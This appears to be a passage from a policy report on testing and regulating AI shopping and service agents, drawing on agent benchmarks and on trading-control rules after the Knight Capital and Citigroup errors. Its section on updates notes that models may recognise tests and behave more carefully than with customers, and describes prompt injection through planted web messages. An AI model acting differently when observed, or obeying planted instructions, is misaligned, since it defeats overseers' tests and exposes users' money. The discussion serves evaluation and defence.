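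The speed limit can be adapted to shopping agents, but the delay would have to be long enough for the user to notice an order and cancel it. A gap of 2.5 seconds gives a gambler a moment to reconsider, while the user of a shopping agent may be asleep. An operator could, for example, hold purchases above £200 for an hour or limit the agent to five orders a day. For purchases that cannot wait, such as the last seat on a flight, the agent could ask for immediate confirmation instead.

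Autoplay is the closest equivalent to unattended purchases, but the ban on it would be hard to copy directly. If users had to approve every order, an agent would be much less useful to people who want it to restock the kitchen without asking. Regulators could require approval only for large, non-refundable or unusual purchases. They could also borrow the standards' rule against automatic top-ups, so that an agent that has spent its budget cannot add more money itself. Some people would get round even these rules. When Britain banned autoplay on slots, some of the callers who complained mentioned "auto clickers", programs that press the button for the player.

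Rules against pressuring users to stay are the hardest to apply to chatbots. A slot game has a limited number of screens and sounds, so a tester can check whether it offers free games to players who are leaving. A chatbot composes a new reply each time, so a tester has to estimate how often it pleads with users who want to leave. The British distinction between major and minor updates also works less well for chatbots, because a new model may change every reply. The rule for shared gambling platforms is a better guide. Under a similar rule, an operator that replaces the model behind thousands of companion characters could have to retest a representative sample, including romantic characters and those popular with teenagers.

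The Commission's criteria also suggest that outsiders should test what users cannot easily see, such as whether a shop's assistant steers them towards more expensive products. The operator could test its own spending caps, but the Stakelogic case is a reason for inspectors to make spot checks as well. They could do this cheaply by giving an agent a £300 limit and a shopping list that costs £310.

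## Tests of agents that shop and handle customer requests

A test house can check a slot game against its published odds, but there is no equivalent figure for an agent that handles refunds or chooses flights. Researchers therefore build an artificial shop or service desk in which they know the right outcome, and count how often the agent reaches it. These tests are useful for finding particular faults, but they are still far from a standard for deciding whether an agent may go on sale. Many of them contain errors, and an agent with a perfect score on a few hundred tasks could still fail often enough to make thousands of mistakes a day in national use.

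### How a simulated service desk works

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with a database of fictional customers and orders, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy that the agent must follow. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. The retail version has 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and the airline version has 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks.

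In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves her the most money, and she wants to know both amounts. In the script, she is also in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages very brief. The only correct outcome is for the agent to return the bottle, change nothing else and tell her the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

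When the conversation ends, ordinary software compares the database with the correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the required facts. The agent passes only if the database matches and the messages include those facts. It can take any steps and use any wording, so nobody has to judge the conversation.

Under this method, an agent that breaks the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking Davis to confirm can still pass, because the database ends up the same. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which matters for consumer protection. A regulator that wants agents to ask for confirmation would have to check the order of events in the audit log as well as the final state.

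### Scores in 2024 and now

Yao and colleagues tested 12 models for their June 2024 paper. The best, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. They examined 36 of its retail failures. In just over half, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong information. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in most of the rest, it completed only part of a longer request.

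GPT-4o was also tested without being given the policy. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, but its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, apparently because it could pass most of the retail tasks by common sense. A test of whether an agent follows rules therefore needs to include some rules that a sensible shop assistant would not guess.

Scores have since risen a great deal. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test for Japan, corrected faults in it and compared recent models in both languages.

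| Model and test | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original English test, 2024 | 35.2% | 61.2% | not included |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, English with corrected scoring | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, English with corrected scoring | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Japanese | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5, Japanese | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |

Agents still fail many tasks in harder tests. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* adds a bank's help desk, where the agent has to find the right procedure among 698 documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks, and 40% when it received the exact documents it needed. The top score has since reached 51.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Sierra also tested telephone agents, which completed 26% to 38% of tasks with background noise and interruptions, while the best text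 agents completed about 85%. If a telephone agent misheard a name or email address, it usually could not recover.

The scoring rule also makes a large difference. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a test of 657 unpublished office workflows that gives partial credit for each objective completed, but no credit for a workflow in which the agent breaks a guardrail. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%, but it completed every objective without breaking a guardrail in only 41.6% of the workflows. The lower figure is more relevant to a customer who needs every part of a request completed, such as both a refund and a change of address.

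### Errors in the tests

Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the script did not tell the simulated customer which of several payment cards to use, so the agent could match the answer key only by luck.

The scoring fault was worse. When a model returned an empty or garbled response, the software treated it as a technical error, retried it and eventually left the conversation out of the results. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under this method, but only 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted those responses as failures. A regulator with a 90% pass mark on the published test would have approved an agent that failed about 70% of the tasks.

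Simulated customers can also cause test failures. In the Japanese retail tests of one strong model, GLM-5.2, a language model attributed 36 failures to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. Real customers misremember order numbers and change their minds, and they may give up halfway through. Before anyone relies on a simulated test for release, the tester should run a sample of the tasks with people and compare the results.

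Such faults are common. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers, reports a manual review of all 580 of its tasks, 101 of which needed correction. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites an audit that found flawed outcome checks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. Fixing them is tedious but feasible. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, uses a curated subset of the tasks and scores accuracy, consistency, predictability, robustness and safety separately.

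Small tests also give imprecise results. If 50 airline tasks are a random sample of customers' requests, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on the Japanese airline tasks is within that margin, so if a rule passed one and failed the other, the result would be largely due to chance.

### How the layout of a shop changes what an agent buys

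Each customer service request has a right answer, but several products could reasonably satisfy a shopper who asks for "a good office lamp". *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures what changes an agent's choice. Its mock shop, ACES, shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a picture of the page and a request to choose something suitable for a typical person.

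The researchers took Amazon listings for eight kinds of product, including toothpaste and washing machines. For each kind, they created 500 versions of the page by randomly shuffling positions, varying prices, ratings and review counts, and adding labels. Because these changes were random, a difference in what the agent bought must come from them and not from the quality of the product.

They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score U that depends on its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. The probability that the agent chooses product j is

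P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) ÷ [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)]

If all eight products were identical, an agent without a position bias would choose each one 12.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4% of the time, based on the published estimates. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle of the top row, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to prefer products towards the right. A shop cannot correct for this by rearranging its page, because different agents favour different positions. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when the agent received a plain list of data with no page layout.

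The agents were also less likely to buy a product marked "Sponsored" and more likely to buy one marked "Overall Pick". Avoiding advertisements may suit the consumer, but the shop awards the "Overall Pick" badge and could use it to steer agents towards products that earn the shop more.

Some choices were plainly mistakes. When products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When the only difference was a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated product in 28.7% of trials. Errors fell as the differences grew, and a shopper loses little by paying 1% too much for a stapler. But these comparisons were very easy, and consumers delegate purchases partly to avoid making them.

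The experiment used models from 2025 and stopped at the search page, so the agents could not open a product's page or read its reviews. Allouah and colleagues' method should stay useful longer than their results, because a tester can shuffle the products on a page for any new agent without knowing which product is the right choice. A regulator could require an operator to report how much the agent's choices change when only the products' positions change.

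### Sellers that adapt to the buyer's agent

Sellers will change their listings once agents do the buying. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI agent some sales data and asked it to rewrite a product's description. The product stayed the same, but one rewrite significantly raised its market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Some of the rewrites may have given buyers useful information, but a test that uses only honest, static listings will miss rewrites that give none.

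*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) puts agents on both sides of a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft. Assistant agents represent customers, and service agents represent businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. For example, an assistant looking for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking can search, exchange messages with several restaurants, receive an order proposal and pay. The researchers know what each customer wants and what each restaurant offers, so they can compare the customer's result with the best one available.

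The leading models came close to the best result when the search function showed them ideal candidates, but their results fell sharply as the market grew. Their most striking fault was a strong tendency to accept the first proposal. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did, which would give businesses more reason to invest in speed than in quality.

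Bansal and colleagues also report that sellers could manipulate the models. The customers and businesses in their study are synthetic, so the size of these effects in a real market is unknown. A tester can easily check for the bias towards the first offer by sending an agent the same offers in a different order and seeing whether its choice changes. An operator could also reduce the bias with ordinary software that holds back all proposals until several have arrived and then shows them in random order.

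### Whether tests expose breaches of the law

An agent can complete its tasks and still break the law, for example by selling a loan without disclosing the interest rate. *REGATTA* (Luong and Sanyal, 2026) examined whether tests would catch such breaches. It used mutation testing, a software engineering technique in which an engineer deliberately plants faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them.

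Luong and Sanyal used three language models to write 180 sets of tests, each with 30 scenarios, for finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and for banking and insurance in Vietnam. They then gave an agent faulty instructions. In one case, the instructions were to report cash transactions above $15,000, when the US threshold is $10,000. A set of tests caught the fault if at least one of its scenarios exposed it.

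A language model first read each scenario and judged whether it should expose the fault. The faulty agent then went through the scenarios, and the same model judged whether its answers did expose the fault. The two verdicts disagreed in about a third of cases. For faults that a hostile user could exploit, the judge predicted that the tests written by the strongest model would catch 67%, but they caught 20% when run. For calculation errors, the judge predicted 20% and the tests caught 38%.

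Officials in China and auditors in California work mostly from documents, so they could approve tests that miss the faults they are meant to catch. To check the tests, an inspector could plant a few faults in a copy of the agent and ask the operator to find them.

The tests also had gaps. On average, only 34% of the sets covered any given legal requirement, and 22 of the 125 requirements were not covered by any set. The missed areas included disclosure of annual percentage rates, a duty that protects ordinary borrowers.

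An audit found that 24 of the 125 requirements in Luong and Sanyal's answer key misstated the law, and only 24 others were free of any defect. AI agents checked the requirements against the legal sources and one of the researchers reviewed the suspected errors, but no lawyer checked the audit. The researchers also ran no fault-free agent for comparison, so some of the faults counted as caught may have been ordinary mistakes. Their exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The difficulty of writing a correct legal answer key is a useful finding for any regulator that plans to use one.

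### Reliability over many tasks

If an agent completes each task correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, it completes all of k tasks correctly with probability pᵏ. An agent with a high success rate per task can therefore still be likely to make at least one error over a year of use.

| Success per task | All of 10 tasks | All of 100 tasks | All of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
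| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes two purchases a week for a household makes about 100 a year. If each purchase has a 99% chance of being correct, 63% of such households would have at least one wrong purchase within the year.

Real errors are not independent, because some tasks are much harder than others. Yao and colleagues measure this by running each task n times and counting the successes, c. They then estimate the probability that k runs of the same task would all succeed, and average it over the tasks:

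passᵏ = average of [C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them from all n. GPT-4o succeeded on 61.2% of retail tasks in a single run. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all eight of eight runs on only 2% of them. The measured figure was just under 25%, because GPT-4o could do some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern on CAR-bench, another test of agents. It scored 67% on a single run and 58% on three runs out of three, compared with the 30% expected if every task had been equally hard.

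An agent's errors may fall repeatedly on the same type of request. For example, an agent with a 1% error rate may serve most people correctly but regularly fail anyone with two payment cards or a refund split across orders. Operators should therefore report results for each type of request as well as the average.

### How many clean runs a regulator would need

If an agent has a true failure rate of q, the probability that it gets through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

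(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 clean runs, or about 474,000 runs if the agent failed once.

Even at a failure rate of one in 100,000, an agent that made 10 million purchases a day would get 100 of them wrong. Hard limits are needed to cap the cost of a single error, because tests can only limit how often errors happen.

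A large company could afford this many runs. One retail conversation in τ-bench cost about 61 cents in 2024, for the agent and the simulated customer together, so 300,000 would have cost about $183,000. The harder problem is that the formula assumes the runs are independent and resemble real use.

Repeating tasks breaks that assumption. A tester could reach 300,000 runs by repeating τ-bench's original 165 tasks about 1,800 times each, but would still have tested only 165 situations. Even if the agent handled all of them perfectly, and they were a random sample of customer requests, it could still fail in up to 1.8% of situations. The tasks are not a random sample, because researchers write them.

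Published tasks can also end up in the material used to build an agent. The Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the examples supplied to the agent included items from the test. Artificial Analysis now gives 45% of the weight in its main index to tests with private questions or answers. A regulator would also have to keep questions or answers private, and replace the tasks regularly.

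### Updates, test recognition and planted instructions

A clean test record applies only to the model version that was tested. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row. Sales moved between products although neither the shop nor the instructions had changed. An operator that changes its model every month cannot realistically run 300,000 new tests each time. It could run a smaller set on both the old and new versions and compare the results, which would catch a large change like this one. It could then release the update in stages to catch rarer faults.

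Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and may behave more carefully than they would with a real customer. Mock shops contain plenty of clues, such as the addresses in nonexistent places in the Japanese version of τ-bench. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, repeating the test gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests, but does not better predict how it will behave in real use.

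Testers can reduce this problem by using real shops and small budgets, as Visa did with its 22 shopping agents. They can also replay past customers' requests, with permission, and record what the agent would have done, without letting it act. After release, an operator should compare the error rate in its audit logs with the rate in its tests. If the agent makes errors five times as often with customers as in tests, the tests were missing something.

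The formula fails for prompt injection for a different reason. Ordinary errors occur at some average rate, but an attacker looks for a planted message that works and then copies it to thousands of web pages. An agent that resisted 99,999 of 100,000 attacks would look very safe on average and could still be easy to rob. Testers therefore need skilled people, or other AI systems, to search for weaknesses and adapt their attacks to the agent's defences. The useful results are the worst damage these attackers achieved and how much effort it took. Testers would have to repeat the tests as new attacks appear, since existing defences may not stop them.

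### Who is writing the standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary technical standards. In its general framework for managing AI risks, it advises companies to set minimum levels of performance and to decide explicitly whether to release a system. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works on tests of whether attackers can hijack agents, and has asked companies and researchers for evidence on agent security.

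The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk. A company can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate is evidence of orderly procedures, but not of how often the company's shopping agent orders the wrong thing.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft technical standards to support the EU AI Act. Following these standards can give companies a legal way to show that they comply with the Act. The two bodies concentrate on AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, so their work will not necessarily produce a test for an agent that buys groceries.

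Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance specifically for agents. In its governance framework for agentic AI, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority warns that several agents working together can produce unpredictable results and failures that spread from one to another. A second framework, from the government's technology agency, identifies an agent's risks based on what the agent can do. Both are guidance rather than a licensing system.

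None of the NIST, ISO or Singapore documents sets a maximum error rate for purchases or refunds. This is understandable, since few people would apply the same limit to buying the wrong brand of toothpaste and booking the wrong flight. But without such limits, two operators could follow the same guidance and release agents of very different quality.

A standard would also need a rule for combining results. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes an index based on an agent's behaviour, the quality of its instructions and data, its legal compliance, and the company's control over it. The index uses a geometric mean, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does. An agent with three scores of 95 and one of 40 would get 77 instead of 81. That is a small penalty for a serious weakness, so the index also has "hard blocks", which prevent approval after a critical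 safety failure or a misuse of tools, however good the other scores are. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which develops the software that calculates the index, so independent researchers should check the index before a regulator adopts it. Hard blocks are a sound idea regardless, because an agent that spends money without permission should not be approved however polite it is.

### Tying compulsory tests to an agent's level of agency

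Not every agent needs the same test, and Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest deciding by how much agency a system has. They treat agency as distinct from intelligence and divide it into three parts:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently the agent keeps the same preferences across tasks;
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds without asking a person;
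- goal persistence, or how long it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

Developers would measure each part inside the model by training a probe, a simple statistical tool that calculates a score from the model's internal calculations. They could then raise or lower the score by adding numbers to those calculations, much as the researchers in the British chatbot trial made a model warmer or colder. Regulators would require tests before release to show that an agent stays controllable and within its assigned level under hostile conditions. They could set lower levels for sensitive uses and a maximum for all agents, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores.

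Probes might reveal tendencies that a model conceals in tests of its behaviour. However, Boddy and Joseph have not built the probes they propose, and they acknowledge that the approach still needs testing on different agents and tasks. Probes also require access to the model's internal workings, which a shop that rents its agent from another company will not have.

A more basic objection is that agency, as they define it, poorly predicts the harm a shopping agent can do. An agent that gives up easily can still buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, while a persistent one may be better for the customer if it keeps looking until it finds the right size. The risk depends more on whether the agent can pay, how much it can spend and whether the user can reverse what it does.

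Regulators can observe all of those from outside the model and can write them into a rule today. An agent that only fills a basket could go on sale after a modest test run by its maker, while one that spends $1,000 without asking might need an independent test with private tasks and planted instructions. Independent operation is the part of Boddy and Joseph's scheme that best fits this approach, and testers can measure it without a probe. They can give the agent 500 shopping requests that each omit something important, such as the price limit, and count how often it buys without asking.

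## Automated share trading after the Knight Capital failure

Regulators of share trading had to limit the losses a single software error could cause well before AI agents began making purchases. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital traded shares for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. US and EU rules require trading firms to put limits between the program that decides on an order and the market that receives it. The same arrangement would suit an agent that books hotels, although it would not stop the agent from choosing a bad hotel.

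### How Knight lost $460 million

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its program SMARS took customers' orders, called parent orders, and divided them into smaller child orders that it sent to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, traced the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight accepted the SEC's decision without admitting or denying its findings.

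The old code, Power Peg, sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to start on 1 August. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker that determines which function the software runs. Knight installed the code over several days from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

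The failure then unfolded in one morning:

1. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
2. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.
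3. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected trades from several sources.
4. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Other investors were also affected, because the price of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

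Knight had some limits, but none that could stop SMARS. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Customers had sent the orders involved before the market opened, so a price check did not apply to them. SMARS also had no check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones.

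Knight needed a cap on the total size of its orders. A cap on each order would probably have made little difference, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Installing the code in stages did not help either, because it went live for customers' orders on every server on the same morning.

### The US market access rule

A rule against this kind of failure was already in force. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker that trades on an exchange, or lets customers trade through its connection, must have controls designed to reject:

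- orders that would take a customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that exceed set limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The rule specifies no dollar limits, so each broker sets its own, but the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund that trades through a broker therefore cannot loosen its credit limit, however good its software is. The broker may delegate some legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but not the financial limits.

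The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. California's planned chatbot audits share this weakness, since they check whether an operator has controls and follows them. Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the SEC did not accept this as certification that the controls complied.

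Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Its trading loss was 38 times as large, so it already had a strong financial reason to install working limits. For a year, neither that reason nor the legal duty led it to do so. An inspector could have found the gap by sending a copy of SMARS some orders that it should refuse.

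### The EU standard for trading algorithms

The US rule focuses on the moment an order leaves the broker, while the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also covers how a firm develops, releases and updates its software. Before using an algorithm, the firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must show, among other things, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and still works when markets are under stress. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the algorithm's release and every substantial update.

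Before the algorithm's first live use, the firm must also set limits on the number of securities and exchanges, the price, value and number of orders, and the positions the algorithm may build up. For example, a firm might restrict a new algorithm to the shares of two companies on one exchange and to orders below €5,000. The firm can then see how the algorithm behaves in a real market while an error would lose little money.

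Every order must then pass automatic checks on its price, value and volume, and the firm must also limit how many messages it sends to an exchange. Another control counts how many times a strategy has run and, after a set number, disables the trading system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. It is meant to stop loops like Knight's, in which each order looks normal and the only fault is the repetition.

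The regulation also requires a "kill functionality" that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. The function cannot reverse completed trades, so it limits the damage only if someone uses it quickly. Both the trader and an independent risk team must therefore monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an unexpected event.

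Each year the firm must assess its own compliance, correct any deficiencies and test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. No authority approves the individual algorithm, so for the software the regime is closest to self-declaration, although supervisors can inspect and punish the firm.

### Warnings that a trader clicked through

A mistake at Citigroup's London trading business shows why a warning is a poor substitute for a limit. On 2 May 2022 a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes what happened to it:

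| Stage | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Blocked on reaching the trading algorithm | about $7 billion |
| Suspended by other automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

The order system used hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which a trader can. It displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode all the soft blocks. A second window then gave the total value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

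The staff who were supposed to notice the error did little better. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's large banks, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that one team failed to react to 284 alerts and that another team's system had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts meant for it. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

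Hard limits prevented most of the damage, but they had gaps. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of an order, although the New York desk had used one since 2013. The $2 billion cap on each company's shares was too high to be of much use for a $58 million order. Citigroup had also loosened one of the automatic controls during the market turbulence at the start of the pandemic and had not reviewed it since. Someone who raises an agent's spending cap for a holiday could likewise forget to lower it, so temporary increases should expire automatically.

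### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Britain kept the EU standard after leaving the Union. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many ran these checks on an internal server that blocked any order that breached a limit. Testing was more uneven. Some firms tested their algorithms in too few market conditions, and those that used another company's algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations. Firms with good testing practices sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined them closely.

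*Information on algorithmic trading controls* (FCA, 2025) reports that the FCA required formal commitments, called attestations, from two firms after the review. Ten firms are a small sample, but the result suggests that hard limits are easier to get right than realistic tests. To design a realistic test, a firm has to anticipate the circumstances that would produce a bad order, which it doesn't have to do to set a limit that catches one.

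In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, published guidance after finding that firms' controls were "not always robust". *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026), which ESMA describes as non-binding, leaves the 2017 regulation unchanged. The guidance does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader can override it or avoid it by splitting a large order into small ones. Firms should check the combined total of the small orders as well as the size of each one, which would catch a loop like Knight's.

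Under the guidance, firms should also consider retesting an algorithm when they retrain a machine-learning component or change an outside supplier, and should watch for small adjustments that add up to a major change. A firm that uses another company's software must be able to suspend it without that company's help. A shop that rents an AI customer-service agent would benefit from the same ability.

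### Four limits on a hotel booking

These rules follow the same principle as a hard limit, that the program choosing an order should not control the limit on it. A limit in the program's own code may fail along with the rest of the program, and a planted message could also lead an AI agent to ignore it.

In the earlier example, where a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York", four limits outside the model would reduce what can go wrong.

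The first is a spending cap. It should cover the whole trip as well as each payment, and it should count bookings as soon as the agent makes them, even if the hotel will charge the card later. Otherwise an agent that receives an error message after each attempt might book the same room again and again. The most it could spend is the smaller of two amounts:

maximum spending = the smaller of (total cap) and (cap per purchase × purchases per hour × hours until someone stops it)

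If an agent's only limit were $300 per purchase, it could spend $144,000 by booking one room a minute while its user slept for eight hours. A total cap of $600 would hold its spending to that amount. A block on duplicates, like the one in the US rule, would stop it after the first room.

A list of permitted merchants works like the trading rules' restrictions on which securities a trader may buy. The card would work only at named hotel chains or booking sites, so a fake hotel website could not charge it. But the list would not screen the thousands of individual hotels on a large booking site, and it would exclude a small family hotel that might have been the best choice.

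The user would have to confirm any booking above a set amount. The confirmation should appear in the user's banking app or another place that the agent cannot operate, and should show the hotel name and price from the payment request. If the agent wrote the confirmation, it could repeat its mistake, and the user would approve a booking that did not match the description.

An off switch should cancel the agent's permission to pay, without relying on the model to follow an instruction to stop. It should also list all the agent's bookings, because the user may still be able to cancel some. Like the trading version, it cannot recover money already spent, for example on a non-refundable room.

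The user should choose the amounts, but the operator's or card issuer's software should store and enforce them. Under the trading rules, the broker sets the limits, but here the money at risk is the user's, and people's budgets differ. The operator could supply cautious defaults for people who never open the settings.

### Signed mandates for agents' payments

Payment companies have started to build such limits into their systems, as OpenAI has with its Wallet. In April 2025 Visa announced Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard announced Agent Pay. Both give the agent a token that stands in for the card number and can carry conditions on its use.

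Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with backers including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, records the user's permission in a mandate. The user signs the mandate with a secret digital key, and others can check the signature without knowing the key. If an agent changed a signed price from $300 to $900, the signature would no longer match.

The protocol requires a different mandate depending on whether the user is there to approve the purchase. If the user is present, they sign a cart mandate, which fixes the hotel, the dates and the exact price. If they want the agent to book later, they sign an intent mandate in advance. This could allow two nights in New York for no more than $600 in total and expire on Friday. Another mandate informs the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

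A signature proves what the user allowed but does not block anything by itself. The mandate becomes a hard limit only if the bank, the card network or the seller's payment system compares it with the purchase and refuses a mismatch. Software can easily compare prices and dates but cannot check whether the hotel is "good", so an intent mandate that contains only that word and a price leaves the agent almost as free as it would be without one. The signed record would still be useful in a dispute because it shows whether the agent exceeded its instructions, though who bears the loss is a separate legal question.

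These schemes are commercial arrangements that no law requires. The US and EU trading rules do not apply to consumers' card purchases. China's Opinions on agents call for agents to stay within the user's authorisation but carry no penalties. EU payment law comes closest, because it requires banks to verify the customer's identity for most online payments and link that check to a specific amount and payee. A signed cart fits this requirement well, but an open-ended instruction to book something later fits it poorly. The law does not require a spending cap or a mandate in any particular format.

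A legislature could require operators to offer a cap that the agent cannot raise, but let the industry choose the format. The market access rule similarly requires limits without specifying the software.

### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

Trading firms have risk managers and compliance staff, and regulators can demand their records. Households have no such staff or oversight, and few people will calibrate an agent's limits or review them every year. Knight and Citigroup also lost their own money, which gave them a reason to improve. An operator may lose nothing when its agent wastes a customer's money, so it has less reason to set a low default limit.

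Share orders are also easier to check than purchases. Each order has a size and a price, and the price can be compared with the current market price. The hotel agent can stay within every limit and still book the wrong week, or a room an hour from the user's meeting. With a cap of $300 a night, it could also book a $300 room when an equally good one costs $180, wasting $120 a night. An operator could adapt the price check to flag rooms that cost much more than similar ones, but it would first have to decide which rooms are similar.

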